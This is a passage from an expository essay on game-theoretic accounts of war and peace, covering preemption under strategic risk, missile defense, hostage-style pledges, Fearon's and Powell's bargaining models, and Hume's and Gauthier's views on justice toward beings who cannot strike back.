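Chassang and Padró i Miquel use the model to reconcile two common opinions, that nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. In their account, the two cases differ in who suffers the extra destruction. A surprise attack makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less so. If a little more firepower does much more damage, a new weapon will hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than it hurts the attacker. But there's a limit to how much damage either side can suffer, and once both can inflict nearly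 that much, who attacks first hardly affects how much each side suffers. They don't test this explanation against data on actual wars.

Their conclusion about nuclear weapons also depends on both sides having a second-strike capability. Without it, F might stay high while S fell sharply. For example, if F were 8, W were −10 and S were −32, a slight doubt would lead to war even though the weapons were extremely destructive, since 2 is less than 22.

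In the model, unequal strength can only make peace harder under complete information, because the stronger side has more to gain by attacking, but under strategic risk it also reduces fear on both sides. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker group gains little by launching one, since it will probably lose anyway.

When the two sides have different payoffs, the condition for peace becomes

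(Π − F₁)(Π − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂)

with both terms on the left positive. The right-hand side is a product because the two sides' fears reinforce each other. If you have a strong reason to strike preemptively, I have more reason to worry about you, and my own reason to strike matters more.

With the medium weapons, two groups that would fight as equals can live in peace if one of them is dominant. Equal groups go to war because 3 × 3 is less than 4 × 4. But if one group becomes much stronger, its F, W and S might be 9, 8 and 7.5, while the weaker group's are 2, −1 and −1.2. The left-hand side is then 1 × 8 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, so peace is possible.

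The weaker group can give up too many weapons. In the example, the stronger group prefers peace by a margin of only 1. If the weaker group disarmed further and the stronger group's F rose to 11, the stronger group would attack for gain, and reassuring it would be pointless. Chassang and Padró i Miquel stress that the weaker side must keep enough force to make predation unattractive. So neither Hobbes's equals, who can all kill each other, nor someone completely defenseless is in the safest position.

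Like the earlier formulas, this condition needs no common scale, so it could apply to agents of different kinds. But the model leaves out bargaining and gives both groups the same benefits from peace, however unequal the groups become. In reality, a dominant agent might demand a larger share, as the less vulnerable species did in the Hawk–Dove game with two populations.

Outside intervention also has different effects when fear is a motive for war. If peacekeepers will stop any war, but only after a delay, an attacker can still profit from surprise and will escape part of the punishment. With complete information, this makes peace harder to sustain. With strategic risk, late intervention may help sustain peace because it limits how much the victim of a surprise attack can lose. It helps most in wars where the victim would otherwise keep falling further behind, and mainly protects the attacker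 in wars where the victim would have recovered and hit back.

### Making oneself harder to hurt

If exposure makes agents attack out of fear, reducing it could help, and Jervis gives several reasons to think so. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase a rabbit even if he trusts his partners, while a well-fed hunter can wait for the stag. A state that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Jervis also discusses a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He thought this might make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to hurry to leave before the others.

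The same reasoning applies to an opponent's exposure. Some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both countries would benefit if the Soviets put their missiles in protected sites. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev assured President Kennedy that he knew the Soviet Union couldn't successfully attack the United States. If Kennedy believed this, he had no reason to strike preemptively.

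But an agent that nobody can hurt has little reason to behave well. Jervis writes that a state that would suffer little if cooperation broke down leaves others "with few hostages for its good behavior", so they will grow worried and arm themselves.

The dispute over missile defense concerns these two effects. In 2002, President George W. Bush began deploying a system to shoot down ballistic missiles. The United States argued that a system that only reduced the damage from a strike couldn't threaten international stability. Russia and China condemned the system as destabilizing. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when one of two otherwise equal countries acquires such a system.

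The shield makes its owner less afraid of a surprise attack, giving it less reason to strike preemptively. It also protects the owner from retaliation, which makes attacking more tempting. With complete information, only the temptation matters, so the shield makes peace harder. With strategic risk, both effects matter, but for different lengths of time. Who attacked first matters only in the opening round. After that, the two countries are at war, and the shield protects its owner in every later round, regardless of who started the war.

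Suppose the shield is worth 1 to its owner in each round of open war. The protection it gives in later rounds adds δ/(1 − δ) to the value of striking first, which is 1 for an impatient country with a δ of 0.5 and 9 for a patient country with a δ of 0.9.

Whether the shield helps overall depends on how much it's worth to a country that has just suffered a surprise attack. Suppose the shield also lowers the payoff of an enemy who strikes its owner first by 1, and that, without a shield, a surprised country does 2 worse in the opening round than one that attacks at the same time as its enemy. If δ is 0.5, the shield makes peace easier when it is worth more than 1.5 to the surprised owner. If δ is 0.9, it would have to be worth more than 13.5, which is impossible here because a shield worth 3 would already remove the whole disadvantage of being surprised.

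Shields are therefore usually destabilizing when countries are patient, and patient countries are the ones that the threat of retaliation restrains best. A shield could still help if it were far more useful against surprise attacks than in open war, which depends on the technology.

Jervis had described a better kind of protection thirty years earlier. Ideally, a state would lose little if another cheated it once, but would lose a lot if cooperation broke down for a long time. It could then risk trusting others and would still have a reason not to exploit them.

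Chassang and Padró i Miquel think a defensive alliance can come close to this. Suppose a third country promises to fight for one of the two countries, but only if that country is attacked by surprise. The protected country has less to fear, and its enemy gains less by attacking it. The protected country is no more tempted to attack than before, since it gets no help in a war it starts. In their model, such an alliance always makes peace easier to sustain when there is strategic risk, but it makes no difference under complete information, because the unprotected country is as exposed as before to an attack by the protected one.

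The ally must be able to tell who attacked first. Otherwise it may help an aggressor, and the alliance becomes another shield. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite the relationship between the United States and Taiwan as a case where this has been an important concern. The American law that replaced the two countries' defense treaty was deliberately written without a collective-defense clause.

### When attackers have the advantage

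The argument so far implies that war is more likely when moving first brings an advantage. Jervis finds some support for this in the First World War. Before it began, governments on both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain a decisive lead. Their admirals did not believe this about fleets, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected ships in port. In 1914 the armies rushed toward each other, while the navies prepared to defend themselves.

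The comparison is useful because it involves the same governments in the same crisis, though armies and navies differ in many other ways. It also shows that a false belief that attackers have the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender. Jervis thinks that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, although war might have broken out anyway.

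Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, accept that an advantage for attackers makes war more likely, but argue that such an advantage can leave states better off. Unlike Chassang and Padró i Miquel, they allow for cases where being attacked is better than attacking. In the simplest version of their model, two identical states face one of four situations.

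| | Attacking a peaceful state pays | Attacking a peaceful state doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers have the advantage** | Both attack | Either peace or a war in which both attack |
| **Defenders have the advantage** | One attacks and the other waits | Peace |

The top right-hand cell is the security dilemma, where both states prefer peace but each will attack if it expects the other to. In the bottom right-hand cell, a state that expects an attack does better to wait for it, so it has no reason to attack out of fear.

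If war is costly enough, neither state attacks even when it is certain to win. Let v be the value of the issues in dispute, g the value of ruling the other's territory, a the amount each state spends on arms and c the cost of the war, all measured per period as shares of a state's resources. Peace is then safe whatever the balance between attack and defense if

c > v/2 + δ(g + a)

A state that wins a war gains the half of the disputed issues that it didn't already have. From the next period on, it also gains the loser's territory and no longer has to spend on arms, because it has no rival left. If the disputed issues are worth 0.4 (v), the territory is worth 0.3 (g), arms spending is 0.1 (a) and the discount factor is 0.9 (δ), the cost of war must exceed 0.56 to deter an attack. If arms spending rises to 0.3, the cost of war must exceed 0.74, so higher arms spending in peacetime makes war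 more attractive.

Offensive advantage therefore does the most harm at intermediate levels. States do best when defense is so easy that they need few weapons. As attacking gets easier, they must spend more on arms to deter each other, which makes them poorer even if they never fight. When neither attackers nor defenders have much of an advantage, extra weapons affect the outcome most, so states put more of their resources into war and the fighting lasts longer. When attackers have a very large advantage, moving first matters more than having extra weapons. Wars then tend to be smaller and shorter, and the winner no longer needs to arm against its rival.

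Bressler and colleagues give the unification of Japan as an example. Warlords fought each other for more than a century because none of them could easily conquer and hold much territory. Around the end of the sixteenth century, new technology and better military organization made conquest easier, and a long period of peace and prosperity followed. In China, the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years, after more than two centuries of war among the states.

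These examples look best to people who lived afterward. In the model, the losing state is eliminated and receives nothing from then on, and its loss is averaged with the winner's gain. Two identical states with even chances might accept such a gamble, but an agent that expected to lose would not. If the agents were of different kinds, the peace that followed might exclude one of them.

Bressler and colleagues are also cautious about their result. Leaders often overestimate how easy it is to attack, as when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. All three expected a quick victory but ended up fighting for years. States can also avoid war by joining a federation, which lets them stop arming against each other.

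## Making a promise credible by having something to lose

An agent may have good reason to make itself vulnerable, because others may refuse to deal with it if they would have no recourse when it cheated them. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money.

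Without courts, agents have to find something else to lose. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who wants to release his prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the prisoner has ever done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it. If he hasn't, he can commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

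The secret serves as a pledge, since the prisoner will suffer if he talks. Older writers call such a pledge a "hostage", because rulers used to hand over relatives to guarantee their treaties. Schelling gives other examples in *The Strategy of Conflict*: enemies drink wine from the same glass, and gangs meet in places so public that neither could escape after massacring the other. He also suggests that two hostile governments could move to the same island and occupy alternate city blocks.

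### How large the pledge must be

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma and each has made a pledge worth H to itself, which it loses if it defects. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs become:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − H |
| Defect | 5 − H, 0 | 1 − H, 1 − H |

Against a player who cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R ≥ T − H, or

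H ≥ T − R

Against a player who defects, it is at least as good if S ≥ P − H, or

H ≥ P − S

The first condition removes the temptation to cheat, and the second removes the fear of being cheated. In this example they require pledges of at least 2 and 1, so a pledge of 2 meets both. Any larger pledge makes cooperating strictly better whatever the other player does.

A pledge of 1.5 would meet only the second condition and turn the game into chicken. Cheating a cooperator would yield 3.5, still more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, but mutual defection would yield −0.5, less than the sucker's payoff of 0.

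Unlike a pledge, ordinary vulnerability may have no effect on an agent's choices, as with the condemned man, and a loss that depends on what the *other* side does can make cooperation harder. If being cheated becomes much more harmful, so that S falls from 0 to −4, removing the fear of it takes a pledge of 5 instead of 1. A pledge of 3 would then leave the players in a stag hunt in which each must be two-thirds sure of the other before it cooperates. Peace in such a game breaks down when the players' judgments differ slightly in the way Chassang and Padró i Miquel studied.

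Both players normally have to pledge, just as Rose and Bill both had to face a loss for cheating, so each should make its pledge conditional on the other's.

Pledges can also partly replace patience in a repeated game. If the impatient player from earlier, whose discount factor δ was 0.3, pledges 1.2, that player no longer gains by cheating, and a patient partner needn't pledge anything.

Dividing an exchange into small steps further reduces the pledge needed. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If they pay in many installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. Each is still tempted to skip the last one, as in any known final round, but a pledge only has to outweigh the gain from skipping that one payment. If 100 equal steps replace the single round above, a pledge of slightly more than 0.02 is enough, provided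 that a player whose partner cheats may stop cooperating without losing its own pledge.

### What makes a good pledge

The economist Oliver Williamson (1983) applied this idea to business in *Credible Commitments*, which connects both promises and threats with investments that are specialized and hard to reverse. A supplier might build a factory to make parts that only one customer can use. Once the factory exists, the customer can threaten to leave unless the price comes down, and a supplier who foresees this may not build it. If the customer first puts up something it would lose by leaving, the factory becomes a safer investment. Williamson says such commitments support exchange, whereas threats are part of rivalry.

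A pledge also carries the risk that the holder will keep it, so the ideal pledge is something the giver values highly but the holder has no use for. Williamson illustrates this with a king who must give up one of his daughters as a hostage. He should send the uglier one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her.

The Scottish king William faced this danger when two of his daughters went to England in 1209, along with hostages given under a treaty. The daughters were supposed to marry sons of King John. According to Weikert's *The Princesses who might have been Hostages*, neither marriage had taken place by 1215, and in 1220 their brother Alexander was still demanding them. The elder daughter eventually married an English official instead of the future king.

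The holder can also be wrong about how much the giver cares about the hostage. In the twelfth century, King Stephen of England held the young son of a baron, John Marshal, to guarantee that John would surrender a castle. John prepared for a siege instead. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, says that Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to John. The pledge also failed because Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy, so John did not lose his son by breaking his promise.

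Differences between agents make it easier to find a hostage that meets Williamson's requirement but harder to verify that it does. If two agents value different things, one of them probably owns something that it treasures and the other has no use for. But the holder has little basis for judging whether the giver really treasures it. Schelling considers this the main drawback of exchanging hostages even between human rulers, since a king who sends his daughter may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. Schelling himself proposed sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. He thought this would rule out an American surprise attack, but he wasn't sure the Russians would be convinced.

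The holder must also be able to tell whether the giver defected, just as an ally that promises to help only the victim must know who attacked first. When nobody can observe this directly, the parties have to rely on something they can see. For example, someone who buys votes in a secret election may pay only if the candidate wins, so a voter who keeps his side of the bargain can still go unpaid.

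Such mistakes limit how large a pledge can be. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), the sociologist Werner Raub analyzes them in a trust game, where one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honor that trust. Only the second player is tempted to cheat, so only he needs to pledge something. Raub shows that if the second player might lose the pledge through bad luck, he will refuse to offer a very valuable one.

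Suppose the second player gets 5 for abusing trust, 3 for honoring it and 1 if nobody trusts him. If he has a 10 percent chance of losing the pledge despite behaving well, the pledge must be worth at least about 2.2 to keep him from abusing trust, and at most 20 for him to be willing to offer it. With a 40 percent chance, the limits are about 3.3 and 5. Above 50 percent, no pledge meets both conditions.

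Raub distinguishes three functions of a pledge, which can bind the person who makes it, signal their intentions, and compensate the other party. In one example, an employer pays to train a new employee. If the employee buys a house near the office, the house binds him by making it more expensive to leave. Buying it may also signal that he plans to stay, because someone who expects a job offer from another city would be less willing to buy. But the employer doesn't get the house if the employee leaves. A contract that makes him repay part of his training costs also compensates the employer.

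Compensation conflicts with the advice to offer something the holder doesn't want. In the simplest model it is also unnecessary, because a player who has pledged enough won't cheat. In *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (1993), psychologist Gideon Keren and Raub worked out when pledges should produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, then ran several experiments to test how well such a model describes what people do. Raub later reviewed these and subsequent experiments, including some by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, and reports that compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

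People therefore seem to want protection in case the other person cheats despite having a reason not to. This makes sense if they aren't sure the other person will respond to incentives as the model assumes. If someone gets 0 from trusting a cheat and 1 from refusing to trust, keeping a forfeited pledge worth 1 to her leaves her no worse off than refusing would have. Raub also mentions a less calculating explanation, that people see the offer of a pledge as kind and want to be kind in return. A different type of agent might not see the offer as kind.

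One way to offer compensation without tempting the holder is to leave the pledge with someone else. Schelling notes that two people who don't trust each other may find a third person they both trust to hold the stakes.

### Incriminating secrets

Criminals can't ask a court to enforce their agreements. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes how they instead give each other incriminating information about themselves as a kind of hostage, so that each knows enough to send the other to prison if betrayed.

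If only one party reveals a secret, it is valuable to the other, who can use it for blackmail. Schelling discusses a story in which a man accidentally learns of a murder. The murderer forces him at gunpoint to leave his fingerprints and other false evidence, so that the police will blame the witness if they find the body. This keeps the witness quiet but gives the murderer complete power over him. Schelling thinks the witness should have insisted on evidence that made both of them look guilty.

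A secret is also hard to give back. A ruler can send a hostage home when a treaty ends, but criminals who end their partnership still know each other's secrets.

Secrets work as pledges because a third party, the police, will act on them. The person who holds the secret doesn't need to be strong, just as a customer doesn't need to be as powerful as the company she sues. An institution that can punish both sides may let very different agents make pledges to each other, but only if both expect it to act.

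### Why costly wars leave room for a bargain

Like a pledge, the prospect of a destructive war gives a party something to lose by defecting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why countries ever fight if they know beforehand that war will harm both. He argues that there should always be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

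Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 to each of them, such as a piece of territory. The first would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War costs the first country a and the second b. The first can therefore expect p − a from fighting, and the second can expect 1 − p − b. If x is the first country's share in a peaceful division, both countries prefer that division to war when

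p − a < x < p + b

If p is 0.6 and each country's cost is 0.1, both countries prefer any share between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. If the costs rise to 0.3 each, the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.9. Its width is the sum of the two costs, a + b, so higher costs create more settlements that both countries prefer to fighting. Each country's cost is measured relative to the value it places on winning, so a country with little to gain has a high cost even if the fighting would do it little damage.

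Exposing only one side also widens the range, but only in the other side's favor. If b rises to 0.3 while a stays at 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second country might accept as little as a tenth of the territory.

A wider range also lets countries settle despite greater disagreement about who would win. Suppose the first country thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, while the second puts that chance at 50 percent. With costs of 0.1 each, the first demands at least 0.65 and the second will concede at most 0.6, so they cannot settle. With costs of 0.2 each, they could agree on anything between 0.55 and 0.7.

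Fearon argues that such disagreements last, even though two rational governments could share what they know, because each has private information and a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians how well Japan's army could fight. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to succeed. Agents of different kinds probably start with even less knowledge of each other's abilities.

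Another objection is that the countries may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) thinks this misses the real problem, because war is itself a wasteful way of awarding the prize by chance. If the first country has a 60 percent chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the prize, fighting is worth 0.48 of the prize to the first country and 0.32 to the second. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 0.6 and 0.4. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

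Countries rarely settle disputes by lottery, because the loser could still start a war. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but at least one will later have reason to break it.

An advantage for whoever attacks first can cause the same problem. Suppose the first country has a 75 percent chance of winning if it attacks and a 50 percent chance if the second does, and war would leave each worse off by 0.1 of the value of what they are dividing. The first country will attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and the second will attack if the first's share is more than 0.6. No division keeps both from attacking, though both would do better if neither did. Fearon notes that expecting to meet again doesn't help if the victim won't survive to retaliate. Larger losses from war do help. If each would lose 0.2, neither will attack when the first country's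 share is between 0.55 and 0.7.

Fearon doubts that this problem often causes war by itself. The governments that feared a first strike in July 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He also finds it farfetched that two countries would fail to coordinate on peace if both preferred it and a lack of trust were the only obstacle. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's later result gives some reason to take that obstacle more seriously, because in their model a very small doubt is enough to prevent coordination on peace.

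### When power is about to shift

A country may start a war it could win now because it expects to be weaker later. Such a power shift, a foreseeable change in which side would win a fight, doesn't make war inevitable. The rising country wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer generous terms. But once it is strong, it will have reason to demand better terms for itself.

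Powell gives an exact condition for when this leads to war. Two countries share a benefit worth 1 in each period. With a discount factor of δ, all present and future benefits together are worth

B = 1/(1 − δ)

Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be the amounts that countries 1 and 2 could each secure by fighting in period t. Country 1 is about to become stronger, so it has to persuade country 2 not to attack now.

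Country 1 can give up the whole benefit in the current period, which is worth 1. But from the next period on, it will never accept less than M₁(t + 1), because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly promise country 2 from then on is B − M₁(t + 1), which is worth δ[B − M₁(t + 1)] today. Country 2 therefore attacks if

M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t + 1)]

Since 1 + δB equals B, Powell can rearrange this as

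δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much country 1's power grows in one period. The right side is what the countries save by not fighting now. Peace fails when the left side is larger, even though neither country is mistaken about anything.

For example, let δ be 0.9, so that B is 10. The winner of a war takes all future benefits, but war destroys 20 percent of them. If country 1's chance of winning is now 40 percent, fighting is worth 3.2 to country 1 and 4.8 to country 2, and peace saves 2. If country 1's chance will rise to 80 percent next period, it can then secure 6.4 of the 10, leaving 3.6 for country 2. The most country 1 can credibly offer today is therefore all of this period's benefit plus the discounted value of that remainder, or 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24. This is less than the 4.8 country 2 expects from fighting now, so country 2 attacks.

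The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If country 1's chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points per period, it would take four periods to reach 80 percent. Country 1 could give up the whole benefit in each of those periods, which would raise the value of its best offer to about 5.8, and country 2 would accept.

Greater mutual vulnerability also helps. In the original example, if war destroyed 40 percent of all future benefits, fighting would be worth only 3.6 to country 2, and country 1 could offer it 5.68. For very patient countries, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share that war destroys and Δ is the rise in country 1's chance of winning.

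| Share of benefits that war destroys | Rise in the chance of winning that would cause war |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 percentage points |
| 40% | more than 67 percentage points |
| 50% | impossible |

If war would destroy half of everything, even a country that goes from certain defeat to certain victory doesn't provoke an attack.

This result assumes that war stays equally destructive. Suppose war would destroy 40 percent of all benefits now, but country 1 will soon be able to win without any destruction. With an 80 percent chance of winning, country 1 could then secure 8, so its best offer today falls to 2.8. Country 2 can get 3.6 by fighting, so it attacks even though war is very destructive. Mutual vulnerability may therefore fail to keep the peace if one side expects the other to stop being vulnerable.

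Fearon stresses that the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where its ally Serbia threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. But the promise would not have been credible, because a stronger Russia would have had reason to push harder anyway. Fearon doesn't think this problem alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

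Concessions can shift power. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to demand more. The war that followed did great harm to both countries.

Powell sees first-strike advantages as another case of the same problem. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his argument, a country that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid power shift. They object that the theory is better at explaining why such wars start than how they end. If a country fights because it can't trust its rival's promises, it is unclear why it would stop before destroying the rival.

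A rising country can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the European custom of "compensation" this way. Countries that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did.

A pledge could also work. In the example where war destroys 20 percent, country 1 has to make fighting in the next period less attractive to itself. If it would lose a pledge worth 0.63 by fighting, it could secure only 5.77 instead of 6.4, and its best offer today would rise just above the 4.8 that country 2 requires. The pledge is worth less than one period's benefit, but it is hard to keep out of country 1's reach, because a country that has become much stronger may be able to retake its pledge by force.

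## Agents who cannot strike back

A country strong enough to retake its pledge by force has little to lose by breaking its word. Plato described a more extreme case in the second book of the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. One of the speakers, Glaucon, tells of a shepherd who finds the ring of Gyges, which can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that anybody with such a ring would do much the same, however just he had seemed before. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, but most of them can't. They also fear being wronged themselves, so they settle for an agreement that nobody will wrong anybody.

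The ring protects the shepherd only because nobody can tell what he has done. The Athenians in Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War needed no such secrecy. In 416 BC they demanded that the small neutral island of Melos submit to them. In the Melian dialogue, Thucydides' account of the negotiation, the Athenian envoys say that justice is an issue only between parties with equal power to compel each other. The Melians argue that Athens is more exposed than it thinks, because if it ever falls it will need the fair treatment it is now refusing others, and because attacking one neutral city will turn the rest into enemies. The envoys accept those risks. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

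### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice would not apply where power was greatly unequal, though kindness still could. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or "make us feel the effects of their resentment", whatever we do to them.

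Hume's conclusion about these creatures depends on his view of what justice is for. He thinks property rules exist because they are useful to people who are only moderately generous and who compete for moderately scarce goods. If goods were unlimited, or everyone were perfectly kind, the rules would serve no purpose. He argues that they would also serve no purpose between humans and the powerless species, because humans would suffer no inconvenience from taking whatever they wanted. No rule against it would arise, and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans permitted it. Hume declines to call this a society because humans would only command and the creatures would only obey.

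He still thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat the creatures gently. Someone who abused them would be inhumane, though not unjust, and human compassion would be their only protection.

Hume says this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to think themselves as superior to American Indians as to animals, and so abandoned all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them. He also says that men in many nations reduce women to something like slavery, but that women's charm and persuasiveness commonly break up the men's alliance against them.

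According to the philosopher Annette Baier, thinking about women led Hume to make equality of power a condition of justice. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Baier points out that his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had no such condition, but had a chapter on the duties of chastity and modesty that society imposes on women. It was natural to wonder whether women had any part in making conventions that burdened them so. Baier also stresses that Hume's imaginary creatures can obey orders and resent their position. They have grievances and lack only the power to make anyone regret causing them.

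On Baier's charitable interpretation, the strong might protect creatures that cannot strike back, but those creatures couldn't count on it. Children can have legal rights even though adults make the laws.

Other readers disagree about who Hume's powerless creatures are meant to be. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) mentions several candidates. Martha Nussbaum thinks Hume's criteria exclude people with disabilities, as well as women and animals. Simon Hope thinks Hume wrote about another species because no such gulf exists between human beings. Brian Barry remarks that humans would be the powerless creatures if they met a species with far better technology.

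### Whether kindness is enough

Zagorac doubts that humanity, in Hume's sense of a disinterested concern for the well-being of others, can protect those who have nothing else to rely on. It extends to every being whose suffering we can sympathize with, but people mostly act on it for the benefit of family and friends, and they don't always help even them when they feel sorry for them. This concern also leaves the inequality between the strong and the weak in place and gives way when the interests of the strong are at stake.

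A stronger party that means well may also override what the weaker party wants. Zagorac takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which travelers with advanced technology find a planet close to ecological disaster. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to leave, so the travelers move them to another planet by force, convinced that they are doing good. The inhabitants survive, but they have no way to make the travelers respect their refusal.

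Hume gave a reason to think that power weakens compassion. In a 1752 essay quoted in Pomona College course notes, he observes that people who grow up with great authority over their fellow creatures commonly show little humanity. If so, compassion, the only protection for creatures who cannot strike back, is likely to be weakest in the people who have the most power over them.

In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* (2019), the economist Robert Sugden gives a more favorable account of duties of humanity, arguing that Hume didn't regard them as weaker than duties of justice. A father's duty to look after his children is as strict as a duty to repay a debt. The two kinds of duty differ in where the feeling of obligation comes from. People naturally sympathize with a hungry child, but they come to care about property rules only because the general practice is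 useful. Duties of humanity can also have the force of law. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants through local property taxes, whether or not the destitute could threaten the taxpayers.

### The argument from mutual advantage

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) attempts to derive morality from self-interest alone. Farrelly (2004), in *Contemporary Political Theory*, reprints the chapter in which Gauthier outlines the theory. The part of it that matters here can be put in six steps:

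1. A rational agent does what best satisfies its own preferences, and it may not care how others fare.
2. When all agents pursue their own advantage without restraint, they often do worse than if they had all held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
3. An agent has reason to accept a restraint if it does better when everyone observes the restraint than when nobody does. It has no other reason to accept one.
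4. Restraint toward another being therefore makes sense only if that being can offer something in return, either by contributing to a joint effort or by refraining from harm.
5. Some beings can offer nothing that the strong couldn't get without restraining themselves.
6. Rational agents therefore have no reason to accept restraints toward those beings, who fall outside justice.

An agent that accepts a restraint may still be tempted to cheat. Gauthier answers that an agent benefits from being the kind that keeps agreements with others who keep theirs, because such agents get opportunities to cooperate that cheats miss.

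Gauthier also rules out bargaining from a position gained by making someone else worse off than if the two had never interacted. If you seize what I have made and then offer me a deal, I may have to accept, but I won't keep to it willingly. This limit gives some protection to a weaker agent whose willing cooperation is valuable. But Gauthier says it "would have no force" among beings who cannot hope to cooperate for mutual advantage.

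In Gauthier's theory, being useful isn't enough to entitle a being to justice. Humans benefit from horses, he notes, but don't cooperate with them and may not benefit them. When one party would gain most by coercing the other, the theory gives that party no reason to refrain. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality" (quoted by Sugden). Many readers take this as proof that the theory is wrong. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Chad Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes Gauthier's reply that we should trust theory rather than intuition.

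### When domination pays better than cooperation

Brian Barry's objection concerns agents who can contribute. As *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) summarizes it, a much stronger party may be able to dominate a weaker one instead of cooperating with it, so a theory based on mutual benefit permits rules that seem deeply unjust.

Suppose a strong agent and a weak one can produce 10 by working together freely. If the strong agent uses force instead, it gets 6 after paying its guards, and the weak agent gets nothing. An equal split of the 10 would give the strong agent only 5, so it prefers force. It will cooperate freely only if its share is at least 6. If the weak agent could resist well enough to reduce the value of forced labor to 4, the strong agent would do better with an equal split. So even in peacetime, how well the weak agent does depends on how much trouble it could cause. The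 philosopher John Rawls described this as "to each according to his threat advantage" and said it was not a conception of justice.

Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that someone who robs us of the advantages of our body gains nothing by it. He seems to have overlooked the possibility that the robber does gain, and the Pomona College notes give slavery as an obvious counterexample.

In a 1990 essay that Farrelly also reprints, Allen Buchanan criticizes theories on which a person has rights only because of her abilities to benefit or harm others, which he calls "strategic capacities". He contrasts these theories with "subject-centered" ones, on which rights depend on features of the individual, such as her needs. Buchanan writes that if all moral rights depended on being able to contribute, testing bullets on people who could never contribute would violate no rights.

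Buchanan also argues that whether a person can contribute depends partly on how others have organized society. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to take part fully in an economy that relies on written contracts, but might have no significant handicap among hunter-gatherers. Choosing between such arrangements means deciding whose interests count for more. A theory that covers only what contributors owe each other provides no basis for assessing that choice.

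The ability to strike back depends on social arrangements too. A worker who can sue her employer would lose that power if the courts closed. Strong agents could therefore disarm others, or deny them access to the courts, and then point out that nobody has any reason to fear the agents they weakened.

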